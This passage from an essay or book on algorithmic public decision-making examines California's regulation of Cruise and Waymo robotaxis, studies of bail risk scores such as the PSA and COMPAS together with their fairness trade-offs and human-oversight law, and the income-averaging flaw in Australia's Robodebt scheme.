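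2 / 1.9 = 1.05 injury crashes per million miles.

With only two crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 3.8. The city had compared the rate with a national average that mixes city streets with country roads. Waymo now uses a matched human benchmark of 3.77 across its cities, so the two crashes were no evidence that its cars were more dangerous than human drivers.

The California Public Utilities Commission was less demanding about evidence in the companies' favour. *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), its decision on Cruise, credited the company with a good safety record because it had reported only five collisions, none with injuries, under a permit that let it charge for driverless rides in part of the city at night. Cruise had driven too little under that permit to establish that its cars were safe. For the same reason, the city's data could not establish that they were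 dangerous.

The commission also dismissed the reports about firefighters and blocked streets as "anecdotes" that were not robust enough to change its decision. It was asking the city for systematic evidence that only the companies could supply, and it had not required them to publish that evidence. The companies had not disclosed how often their cars stopped unexpectedly, and they had claimed confidentiality for much of the data they gave the commission, so the public saw only a redacted version. The commission acknowledged that its reporting rules might be inadequate.

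### Three votes to one

The commissioners voted on 10 August 2023, after six and a half hours of public comment. Alice Reynolds, Darcie Houck and John Reynolds voted for both companies. Genevieve Shiroma voted against, and Karen Douglas was absent. Shiroma wanted to wait until 1 November so that the companies could explain how they would keep their cars out of emergency scenes.

John Reynolds had been a lawyer at Cruise from 2019 to 2021. He broke no rule, because the law barred him from voting on the company's affairs for only one year, but his case shows a familiar weakness of expert administration. People who understand a new industry have often worked in it, and the public may reasonably doubt their independence. Reynolds accused opponents of relying on anecdotes, but he conceded in the California Public Utilities Commission's *CPUC Approves Permits for Cruise and Waymo to Charge Fares*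 (2023) that "we do not yet have the data" to compare the cars with human drivers.

The vote changed less on the streets than its opponents implied, because both companies could already give free driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. It let them charge for those rides, which gave them a reason to expand. Cruise had 303 cars, and its chief executive thought the city could handle several thousand. San Francisco had asked the commission to keep the cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and to let the fleets grow only in fixed steps. The commission refused to limit hours, area or fleet size because the DMV had already approved the cars for the whole city at all times.

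The DMV had approved the car and the commission had approved the taxi service, but neither had decided how many of these cars San Francisco could cope with, given that they sometimes blocked fire engines. The day after the vote, ten Cruise cars stalled in the North Beach neighbourhood and caused a traffic jam, the California Globe reported. The city asked the commission to suspend its decision and hear the case again.

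### Cruise leaves out the dragging

At about 9.30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an unidentified vehicle hit a woman on a crossing at Fifth and Market Streets and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. According to Fortune (2024), the software had wrongly classified the accident as a side-impact collision.

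Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact because it clears the lane. But a human driver who had just felt his car run over someone would have known not to pull over. The case resembles Meehl's broken leg, except that the car had no driver to notice the decisive fact.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. In its *Order of Suspension* (2023), the California DMV stated that the video it saw there ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not mention the second movement. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the full video and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended the permits that let Cruise run cars without a safety driver. Its main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Under the commission's rules, a company that loses its DMV permit automatically loses its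 right to carry passengers, so Cruise also lost the approval the commission had given it in August.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. According to Cruise, the firm concluded that staff had played, or tried to play, the full video in the meetings, and that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. The firm also found that staff had not mentioned the dragging. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), a legal scholar, noted that the firm's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that its report did not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

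Cruise's written reports matter more than the argument about the video. On 3 October it sent NHTSA, the federal regulator, a report that was supposed to describe what happened before, during and after the crash but omitted the dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA a full copy of the video that day, but it did not correct the written account, even in a second report ten days after the crash. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of filing a false record and would pay $500,000. The utilities commission had already fined Cruise $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which the company withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024).

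These sums are small for a subsidiary of General Motors. The suspension cost Cruise far more, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business.

The software made the first error, and people at Cruise made the second when they left the dragging out of their account. Regulators depended on them because a driverless car's own recording is usually the best evidence of how it crashed, and the company owns that recording. The DMV responded well once it had the facts, suspending Cruise 11 days after it received the full video, but it had to learn from another agency that there was more footage.

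### Had the city seen it coming?

After the suspension, San Francisco could claim that it had been right. In *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), the city attorney, David Chiu, again called on the commission to reverse its decision.

But city officials had complained mostly about cars that stopped and would not move, while this car moved when it should have stayed still. The city's proposed limits might not have prevented the crash, because Cruise was already allowed to offer free driverless rides at Fifth and Market at that hour before the August vote.

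Shiroma's delay might have changed the decision, though it probably wouldn't have prevented the crash. If the commission had waited until 1 November, it would have voted eight days after the DMV suspended Cruise, and it could hardly have approved the company's expansion.

Later events lend some support to the city's warnings. Three days before the vote, its officials told the commission that driverless cars needed to get better at recognising cones and caution tape, and to respond promptly to officers directing traffic. The officials also reported that both companies had blamed some incidents on mistakes by remote workers. In January 2026 a remote worker's mistake sent a Waymo past a stopped school bus in Austin. Waymo also had to recall its cars that year because of problems involving cones and officers directing traffic.

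### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025. In April and May 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix missed signs that a ramp was closed and drove into freeway construction zones, and seven more in the San Francisco area drove between cones into lanes under construction. In its recall notice, Waymo said that the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Waymo gave three free rides to Elliot Slade, a passenger who said that his car had sped through a construction zone with the police chasing it, and that he and his fiancée thought they were about to die.

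Waymo stopped using freeways, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles and resumed freeway service in the summer. Three more of its cars then entered closed construction zones on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on separate occasions. Another tried to get around a highway patrol car that was deliberately slowing traffic, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. In mid-November the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard" and will keep the restriction until Waymo shows they can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. The cars may still use ordinary streets. Waymo also suspended its freeway service in other states.

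The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo filed two more recalls with NHTSA on 19 November. One covers closed freeway lanes, and Waymo is still working on the remedy. The other covers officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's signal and then something briefly blocked its view of him. Waymo finished the update for that recall on 6 November.

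Nobody was hurt in the closed lanes, so the DMV acted on near misses alone. Human drivers also stray into roadworks, as Waymo could point out, but no one seems to have measured how often. Waymo's excellent injury record is of little help here because the human benchmark behind it excludes freeways. A road crew working behind cones also relies on every driver to understand what the cones mean. After a recall failed to stop the problem, it was reasonable to make Waymo prove its next fix before using it at 65 mph.

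The order is also better regulation than the 2023 vote. The utilities commission had written that near misses could be "important leading indicators" of serious accidents, but then approved both companies without conditions. The DMV treated near misses as a warning and restricted only the kind of driving that had gone wrong.

### Driving as self-government

All these decisions treated driverless taxis mainly as a question of safety. Matthew Crawford, the critic of algorithmic government, objects to this in his book *Why We Drive* (2020). He thinks safety is one good among several, and that people who invoke it are seldom asked what they would give up for it. Driving is a skill that people use to look after themselves and cooperate with strangers. At a junction without traffic lights, for example, drivers watch one another and work out who goes first. Crawford follows Tocqueville in thinking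 that citizens learn to govern themselves through small, everyday habits of this kind, and that they lose the practice if a machine directs all the traffic.

He is right that societies don't put safety before everything else. A national speed limit of 20 mph would save a great many lives, but hardly anyone wants one. The San Francisco hearing also covered more than safety. The Teamsters and the California Labor Federation opposed the expansion because it threatened drivers' jobs, while two other union branches, which had signed agreements with Cruise, supported it. Jobs were not among the four aims the commission had set in 2020, so testimony about them could not affect the legal test.

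Crawford's argument has a difficulty, because drivers do not bear all the risk of their own freedom. A climber who values danger mostly endangers himself, but a driver also endangers pedestrians and cyclists, who gain nothing from his skill and never agreed to the risk. Another vehicle hit the woman at Fifth and Market before the Cruise car reached her. If driverless taxis injure far fewer pedestrians per mile, as Waymo's record suggests, then anyone defending human driving has to explain why pedestrians should accept the extra injuries.

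Many people also cannot drive. The American Council of the Blind supported both companies' applications, and for its members a driverless taxi offers more independence. Disability advocates did not all agree, and San Francisco's disability office joined the city's protest. A driverless taxi doesn't stop anybody from driving, so Crawford's argument would be stronger if a government banned human drivers, or if insurers made driving too expensive for ordinary people.

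It already has more force if self-government means a city's residents deciding together how to use their streets. San Franciscans could speak about that for six and a half hours, but neither they nor their elected officials could decide it.

### What a local decision would have changed

In New York State, elected politicians have kept the decision, and state law blocks driverless taxis. In early 2026 the governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed allowing them outside New York City, but withdrew the proposal because it lacked support in the legislature. Legislators there could weigh taxi drivers' jobs openly, and voters who disagree can remove them. But if Waymo's cars would be as safe in Buffalo as they have been in Phoenix, the refusal means that some people in Buffalo will be hurt in crashes that the cars would have avoided. This harm is easy to overlook because none of those people will know that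 a driverless car would have prevented it.

Every member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors opposed the expansion of Waymo as well as Cruise, although the city had acknowledged that most of the incidents in its protest did not involve Waymo. The city said it could not tell whether Waymo's cars were better or had simply driven fewer miles. A vote by the supervisors could easily have held back Waymo, the safer company, because of Cruise's failures, whereas the DMV suspended Cruise and let Waymo continue.

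The city's transport officials had asked for limits short of a ban. They wanted the companies to expand in stages, and to publish how often their cars stopped unexpectedly and what happened as a result. Expanding in stages would have delayed some of the benefit. Publishing the data would have cost the companies very little, and it would have shown whether Waymo's cars really blocked the streets less often than Cruise's, which the city could not determine. The commission's experts were right about the city's crash statistics, but firefighters knew more than they did about what happened at fires. The commission could have used that knowledge without handing the decision to the city.

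Los Angeles objected again when the California Public Utilities Commission approved a later expansion by Waymo. The city's transport department argued that the commission should have added protections for the public and waited for the outcomes of a federal investigation and litigation over the San Francisco decision. The commission refused to rehear the case.

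## Risk scores and judges in bail decisions

The American public has more say over bail than San Francisco's residents had over driverless taxis, which they could not vote on. Many states elect their judges, and in 2020 Californians voted directly on whether risk scores should replace cash bail. In bail cases, a risk score is a number, calculated from recorded facts about a defendant, that estimates how likely he is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial.

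After an arrest, a judge decides where the defendant will wait for his trial. She can release him on his promise to return, require cash bail (a deposit he loses if he misses court) or keep him in jail. No court has convicted him yet, and he may lose his job if he spends a few weeks in jail. Jail also makes defendants more likely to plead guilty, as the economists Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang found in 2018. The judge has to weigh these harms against the chance that the defendant will disappear or hurt someone. Part of her task is therefore to make a prediction, and formulas usually match or beat experts at predictions of this kind.

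### Nine facts and a recommendation

Researchers have studied the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) more closely than most risk scores. The foundation Arnold Ventures funded its development, and dozens of American jurisdictions use it. It uses the defendant's age and eight facts about his criminal history, but not race or gender. It rates the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and adds a warning flag if the risk of violence is high.

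*If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) explains that the PSA assigns each fact a whole number of points and converts the points into a score. These are the points for a new crime.

| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 2 |
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 |
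| Earlier violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for more |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | 2 |

A 22-year-old with a pending charge and one misdemeanour conviction gets 2 points for his age, 3 for the charge and 1 for the conviction. The total of 6 gives him a score of 4. If he were a year older, he would have 4 points and a score of 3. His lawyer can check this sum by hand, which is an advantage over a trained model with thousands of parameters.

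A separate table, the Decision Making Framework, turns the risk scores into a recommendation for the judge. Local courts, prosecutors and public defenders choose what goes into the table, and their choices usually reflect local policy, state law and the money available for supervision. Two counties can therefore make different recommendations for a defendant with the same scores.

The PSA's accuracy varies from place to place. *Public safety assessment*, a study of 164,597 cases in Kentucky, found the PSA's accuracy in line with the field's generally accepted standards. But *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) advised the county to limit its use of the score that predicts missed court dates when deciding what services to provide.

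### A simulation in New York

The best-known evidence for using algorithms in bail decisions comes from New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model on past cases and simulated what would have happened if its predictions had determined who was jailed. Using the model could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent without changing the number of people jailed, or reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. The simulated gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities.

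"Crime" in this study mainly means a missed court date, because New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would come back to court. The researchers also found reductions in every other outcome they checked, including violent crime.

Judges seemed to miss some very risky defendants. They released almost half of the 1 per cent with the model's highest risk scores, and about 63 per cent of those released were arrested again.

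A model's bail decisions are hard to evaluate because the data don't show what a defendant jailed by a judge would have done if the model had released him. His outcome can be estimated from those of released defendants with similar records, but the judge may have jailed him for a reason that isn't in the file, such as a threat he made in court. The estimate would then understate the danger of releasing him and make the model's decision look better than it was.

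Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided the problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so both kinds of judge see similar defendants.

- The lenient judge releases 900 people, and 180 of them miss court.
- The strict judge releases 800 people, and 152 of them miss court.
- The model starts with the lenient judge's 900 and jails the 100 it considers riskiest. Of those 100, 50 had missed court, so 130 of the remaining 800 did.

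The strict judge's 100 extra jailings prevented 28 missed court dates, while the model's 100 prevented 50. The outcomes are known for everyone the model selected, because it selected only from people the lenient judge had released. In the real data, the stricter judges could have achieved their reduction in crime with about half as many additional jailings.

But this comparison can only show what would happen if a model made lenient judges stricter, not what would happen if it released people whom even lenient judges jail. The two headline figures depend on such releases, so they require an assumption about how those people would have behaved. I would put more weight on the comparison between judges, which supports the same conclusion without that assumption.

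The simulation also assumes that courts follow the model's choices, but in practice a judge reads the score and then makes her own decision.

### Kentucky and Virginia

In 2011, Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory, using its own scoring tool, and told judges to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without cash bail unless they had a reason not to. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson wrote that there was virtually no evidence on the effects of such tools in practice, and used Kentucky's records to study them.

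The share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, according to The Intercept (2020). By the start of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared because judges were returning to their old habits. Total releases rose much less than 13 points, since many of the people who no longer needed bail would have paid it anyway. Missed court dates and new arrests also increased, and none of these results resembled those of the New York simulation.

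The tool's sponsor, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, reported much better results. Kentucky switched to the PSA in July 2013, and a year later the foundation's *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment* (2014) reported that crime among released defendants had fallen by close to 15 per cent, while more defendants were released. Six months of before-and-after figures cannot separate the effect of a score from the effects of other changes. The foundation's successor, Arnold Ventures, has since been more careful. It added a notice to an article about Lucas County, Ohio, admitting that the research behind the article's conclusions could not be reproduced, and published a new analysis.

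Part of Kentucky's initial change may have come from the recommendation rather than the prediction. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, by the economist Alex Albright, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in borderline cases. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) points out that decisions changed even where the predictions had not. One plausible reason is that the recommendation protects the judge from blame. If she releases a man who then robs a shop, she can say she followed the official advice.

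Virginia used risk scores in sentencing, which comes later than bail, after conviction. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to the scores but systematically departed from the recommendations. People with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones. The state had told judges that the tool was meant to reduce the prison population, but according to the announcement of Stevenson's 2021 lecture at the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, there was no net fall in incarceration and no detectable benefit to public safety. In an earlier version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

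Many of the judges' departures from the score favoured young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so their youth raises their risk scores. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old man for the same act. A researcher who evaluates judges only on how well they predict reoffending will count that mercy as a mistake. Some of it probably was poor prediction, but a judge who understood the risk perfectly could still be lenient because of a defendant's youth.

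### When judges overrule the score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured how well judges spot exceptions. Their data cover bail decisions in one American city from October 2016, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. The researchers faced the same problem of missing outcomes as the New York study, and also used differences between judges to address it.

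Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. So some bail cases do involve important facts that the algorithm misses, and some judges can recognise them. To use this finding, a court would let those judges override freely and restrain the rest, but it would first need years of data on each judge. I also doubt that elected judges would accept the ranking.

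Elections don't seem to improve judges' bail decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but returned to normal afterwards. Misconduct before trial hardly changed, so defendants with bail hearings in the weeks before an election faced a higher chance of jail for little public benefit. Woodrow Wilson hoped that a visible official would answer to the public for his decisions, and these judges did respond to the public, but their decisions did not improve.

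### Two randomised trials

Comparisons between judges depend on assumptions about how courts assign cases. A trial can avoid most of these assumptions by randomly choosing the cases in which the judge sees the risk score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes such a trial, which ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The commissioner, the court official who decides bail there, saw the PSA and its recommendation in only half of the hearings. In every case, he had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest.

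Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that showing commissioners the score modestly shifted their decisions in the recommended direction. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new crime, commissioners released 45 per cent without cash bail when they saw the score and 58 per cent when they did not. But 28 per cent of defendants in the group whose commissioners saw the score were arrested or charged again, compared with 27 per cent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not differ significantly either.

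The researchers offer two tentative explanations. The score may have separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in Dane County, where people with different scores missed court dates at surprisingly similar rates. Bail itself may also have very little effect. The researchers estimate that the commissioner's bail decision would change the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of defendants.

The second explanation would be enough by itself. In the interim data, judges who saw the score agreed with it in about 6 more cases per 100. If bail affects the behaviour of one defendant in 20, those 6 changed decisions would alter about 0.3 outcomes per 100 cases, too few for a trial of this size to detect. The New York simulation was about jailing defendants, who cannot miss court while in jail, so the two results are less contradictory than they look.

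Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used interim data on 1,891 Dane County cases and found that giving commissioners the score did not make their decisions more accurate. Following the score automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the commissioners, because it would have imposed bail on more people who would have caused no trouble. The researchers also tested Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024, and found that it too was harsher than the commissioners. This result provides little evidence about what current systems could do, because Llama 3 is now an old model and was given only the facts behind the PSA, not the police account.

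*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases from a second trial, in four Utah counties, which had quite different results. Utah's judges made the first decision from a paper file, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer. The table compares the two trials. Its Dane County figures come from an earlier version of the accuracy study by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024). The Utah figures in the bottom two rows were calculated by subtraction, and "bail" in the Utah recommendations includes anything stricter than simple release.

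| Share of cases (%) | Dane, score hidden | Dane, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA: release. Judge: release | 54.1 | 57.3 | 13.3 | 18.0 |
| PSA: release. Judge: bail | 9.4 | 7.4 | 52.7 | 46.1 |
| PSA: bail. Judge: release | 20.7 | 17.1 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| PSA: bail. Judge: bail | 15.8 | 18.2 | 29.0 | 30.3 |
| All cases with bail | 25.2 | 25.6 | 81.7 | 76.4 |

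Officials were more lenient than the PSA in Dane County and far harsher than it in Utah. Showing officials the score in Dane County changed who had to pay bail but hardly changed how many did. In Utah, it reduced the use of bail by about five percentage points, though judges still required bail in most cases where the PSA recommended release. A score's effect therefore depends heavily on how local judges made decisions before they had it, so a result from one county is a poor guide to results in another.

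### The price of a needless jailing

Whether Utah's change was an improvement depends on how bad it is to demand bail from someone who didn't need it. Suppose jail reliably prevents crime, and a needless jailing is *k* times as bad as a release that ends in a new crime. If the defendant's risk is *p*, jailing him is worth it only when

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. If a needless jailing is twice as bad, the threshold rises to 67 per cent, and if it is only a quarter as bad, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. Data on defendants cannot determine *k*, so the people who fill in the local table of recommendations have to choose it, perhaps without noticing.

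Ben-Michael and colleagues instead asked which values of *k* would favour the commissioners over the PSA alone. For new crimes, the commissioners were clearly better if needless bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed reoffender. Below that ratio the results were inconclusive, and the PSA was not clearly better at any value they tried.

Imai and colleagues add that a judge needs to know not only the risk that a defendant will commit a crime if released, but also what the defendant would do if she set bail. They divide defendants into four types: people who will stay out of trouble either way, people who will reoffend unless bail is set, people who will reoffend either way, and people who will reoffend only if bail is set, perhaps because they lose their jobs. Two defendants can have the same risk score even if bail would stop only one of them from reoffending, and there is a case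 for bail only with that one.

Their proposed "triage score" would take these differences into account. So far they have a method for evaluating decisions, but no score that a court could use. In the Utah data, the case for showing judges the PSA generally grew stronger as the assumed burden of cash bail rose. Under other assumptions, the judges did better without it, or the result was unclear.

### Two kinds of fairness

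A score can also treat two groups equally in one sense and unequally in another. The dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score from a company then called Northpointe, made this problem famous. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an analysis of the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of the black defendants as medium or high risk, but 23 per cent of the white ones.

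Northpointe replied that a given rating meant about the same thing for both groups. Among those rated medium or high risk, 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants were arrested again. Both sides' figures were correct. A simplified example with 1,000 people in each group shows how this is possible. In both groups, 60 per cent of the people flagged as high risk reoffend, and the score flags 70 per cent of those who reoffend.

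| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| – of whom flagged (70%) | 350 | 140 |
| All people flagged | 583 | 233 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 233 | 93 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False alarms among them | 47% | 12% |

A law-abiding member of group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one of group B, even though a flag is equally reliable in both. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the general relation in 2017. If *b* is the share of a group who reoffend, *c* the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *d* the share of reoffenders flagged, then

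false alarm rate = *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *c*) / *c* × *d*.

When *b* differs between groups, at least one of the other three quantities must also differ, unless the score produces no false alarms. If a good enough predictor existed, a designer could cut group A's false-alarm rate to 12 per cent while still flagging 70 per cent of its reoffenders. About 86 per cent of the people flagged in group A would then reoffend, and a judge who treated a flag the same way in both groups would be too lenient towards A or too harsh towards B.

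A judge who sorts people into risky and safe also faces this conflict if the groups reoffend at different rates, but nobody can see it until someone collects and counts her decisions. COMPAS scores made the disparity in Broward County easy to measure, but they were difficult to challenge because the company kept its formula secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS at sentencing, provided that the score did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings.

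I don't think either side's measure is the correct one. A judge interpreting a score needs Northpointe's, while an innocent man would care more about ProPublica's, which reflects his chance of being mistaken for a criminal. Choosing between them is a political decision, which a software company had in effect made for Broward County.

### What an arrest measures

The arithmetic also assumes that the number of reoffenders is known, but courts, like parole boards, know only who gets arrested again. Suppose 40 of every 100 people in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend by committing a minor drug offence, and the police catch half of them in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second. The recorded reoffending rates will be 20 and 10 per cent. A score trained on these records will rate people in the first neighbourhood as riskier, and it will appear accurate when researchers check it against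 later arrests.

Missed court dates are a loose proxy for flight. In the Utah trial, a defendant counted as having failed to appear if the court issued a warrant after he missed a required date. That definition covers both a man who fled the state and a man who couldn't get time off work. A text message reminder might help the second man, but a judge can't tell from the risk score which kind of defendant she has in front of her.

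Removing race from the inputs does not solve this, since criminal records already reflect where the police looked. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson calls the usual remedies, including dropping inputs that correlate with race and adjusting the algorithm, "at best superficial and at worst counterproductive". She argues that the problem is prediction itself, which projects past inequality into the future whether a person or an algorithm does it. If so, going back to unaided judges wouldn't help either. Records of violent crime are probably less affected, because victims report many of these crimes and the police have less choice about where to look.

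### California votes on it

In 2018 California's legislature passed a law to abolish cash bail and have courts use risk assessment to decide which defendants to release before trial. The bail industry, which stood to lose its business, collected enough signatures to force a referendum. In November 2020 about 56 per cent of voters rejected the law, which appeared on the ballot as Proposition 25.

Some opponents of the measure also disliked cash bail. Human Rights Watch and the California branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, opposed it partly because they feared that the scores would build in racial bias. The ballot offered no way to end cash bail without adopting risk scores, so voters who disliked both had to pick one. This makes the result hard to read as a judgement on algorithms.

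The result also left in place the risk tools that many counties were already using alongside bail. A few months later, in March 2021, the state's supreme court ruled that judges may not keep someone in jail just because they cannot afford bail.

### The human in charge

European law tries to guarantee a human decision-maker. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws come with safeguards, usually including the right to have a person look at the case and to contest the result. A separate directive sets a similar rule for criminal justice authorities.

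The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a company can calculate a score, pass it to someone else and say that the other party made the decision. The European Court of Justice addressed this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A woman whose loan application had failed wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

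The ruling's meaning is less clear for an official who sometimes disagrees with the score. Commissioners in Dane County departed from the PSA in about a quarter of cases even when they could see it, so it is hard to say that the score determined their decisions. An official who departed from it once in 500 cases would be much more like the lender.

The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, which include some used by courts, police and welfare agencies. Under Article 14, designers must build these systems so that a person can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. The person must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed them to December 2027 for most high-risk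 uses and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. They might not apply to a simple points system like the PSA, because the Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs.

The legal scholar Ben Green doubts that such rules can work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. They accept the algorithm's mistakes and overrule its correct recommendations. Worse, he argues, human oversight makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets the agency blame the overseer when something goes wrong. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, except that here the law creates the role of the person who takes the blame.

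The bail studies support much of Green's case. In the one city where researchers measured it, nine judges in ten made things worse by overriding the algorithm, even though they had legal training and full authority to disagree. Making them aware of automation bias wouldn't have helped, since their problem was closer to trusting the algorithm too little. But Green's argument concerns the overseer as a detector of errors, and judges do other things too. A judge can listen to a defendant who says that the record belongs to his brother, and the defendant can appeal against the judge's decision. In Dane County, the humans also did better than the score would have done alone.

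Green wants agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate, and to give evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the algorithm. Dane County came closer to this than most places by testing the PSA on its own commissioners. The county needed two and a half years of hearings and two more years of follow-up to learn that the score made no measurable difference. An agency that has already bought its software may not want to wait that long.

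## Automated welfare assessments in Australia

Australia's Department of Human Services also piloted an automated system, but began relying on it without waiting for a proper evaluation. It compared the income benefit recipients had declared with their tax records, and demanded repayment if it calculated an overpayment. The system, known in Australia as Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019 under several official names. According to the Federal Court judge Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

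Robodebt's central step was a division that anyone could do on paper. The scheme used no trained model, and a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* said it was not technically an AI system. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023.

### How averaging created debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so someone who earns nothing in one fortnight gets help for it, whatever they earned earlier in the year. The tax office's figures came from employers, who had to report only a total and the period it covered, which could be the whole financial year. To compare these figures with fortnightly earnings, the department's computer divided each total evenly among the fortnights in its period. Unless the person supplied better information, it treated the result as their income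 in each of those fortnights.

Suppose that Mia earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13, in which she earns nothing. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year. Averaging gives

26,000 / 26 = $1,000 a fortnight,

including the 13 fortnights for which she truthfully declared no income. To turn this into a debt, take a simplified benefit with invented rates, which pays $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $150. An income of $1,000 would reduce it by

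(1,000 − 150) × 0.5 = $425,

so the computer concludes that Mia received 13 × 425 = $5,525 too much. The department also added a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring her bill to $6,077.50. In fact she owes nothing.

Averaging gave the right result for some people. For example, if Noah earns $1,000 every fortnight of the year, claims benefit in 13 of those fortnights and declares no income, averaging correctly puts his income at $1,000 for each fortnight he claimed.

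| | Mia | Noah |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Earnings in each other fortnight | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Total in the tax record | $26,000 | $26,000 |
| Actual overpayment | $0 | $5,525 |
| Overpayment according to averaging | $5,525 | $5,525 |

The computer could not distinguish Mia's case from Noah's because it had only the annual total. It failed Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking test because it would have reported a debt whether or not there was one. A mismatch between tax and benefit records is still a good reason to look into a case, and the department had used it that way for years. Under Robodebt, the department averaged the annual total and treated the resulting mismatch as proof of a debt.

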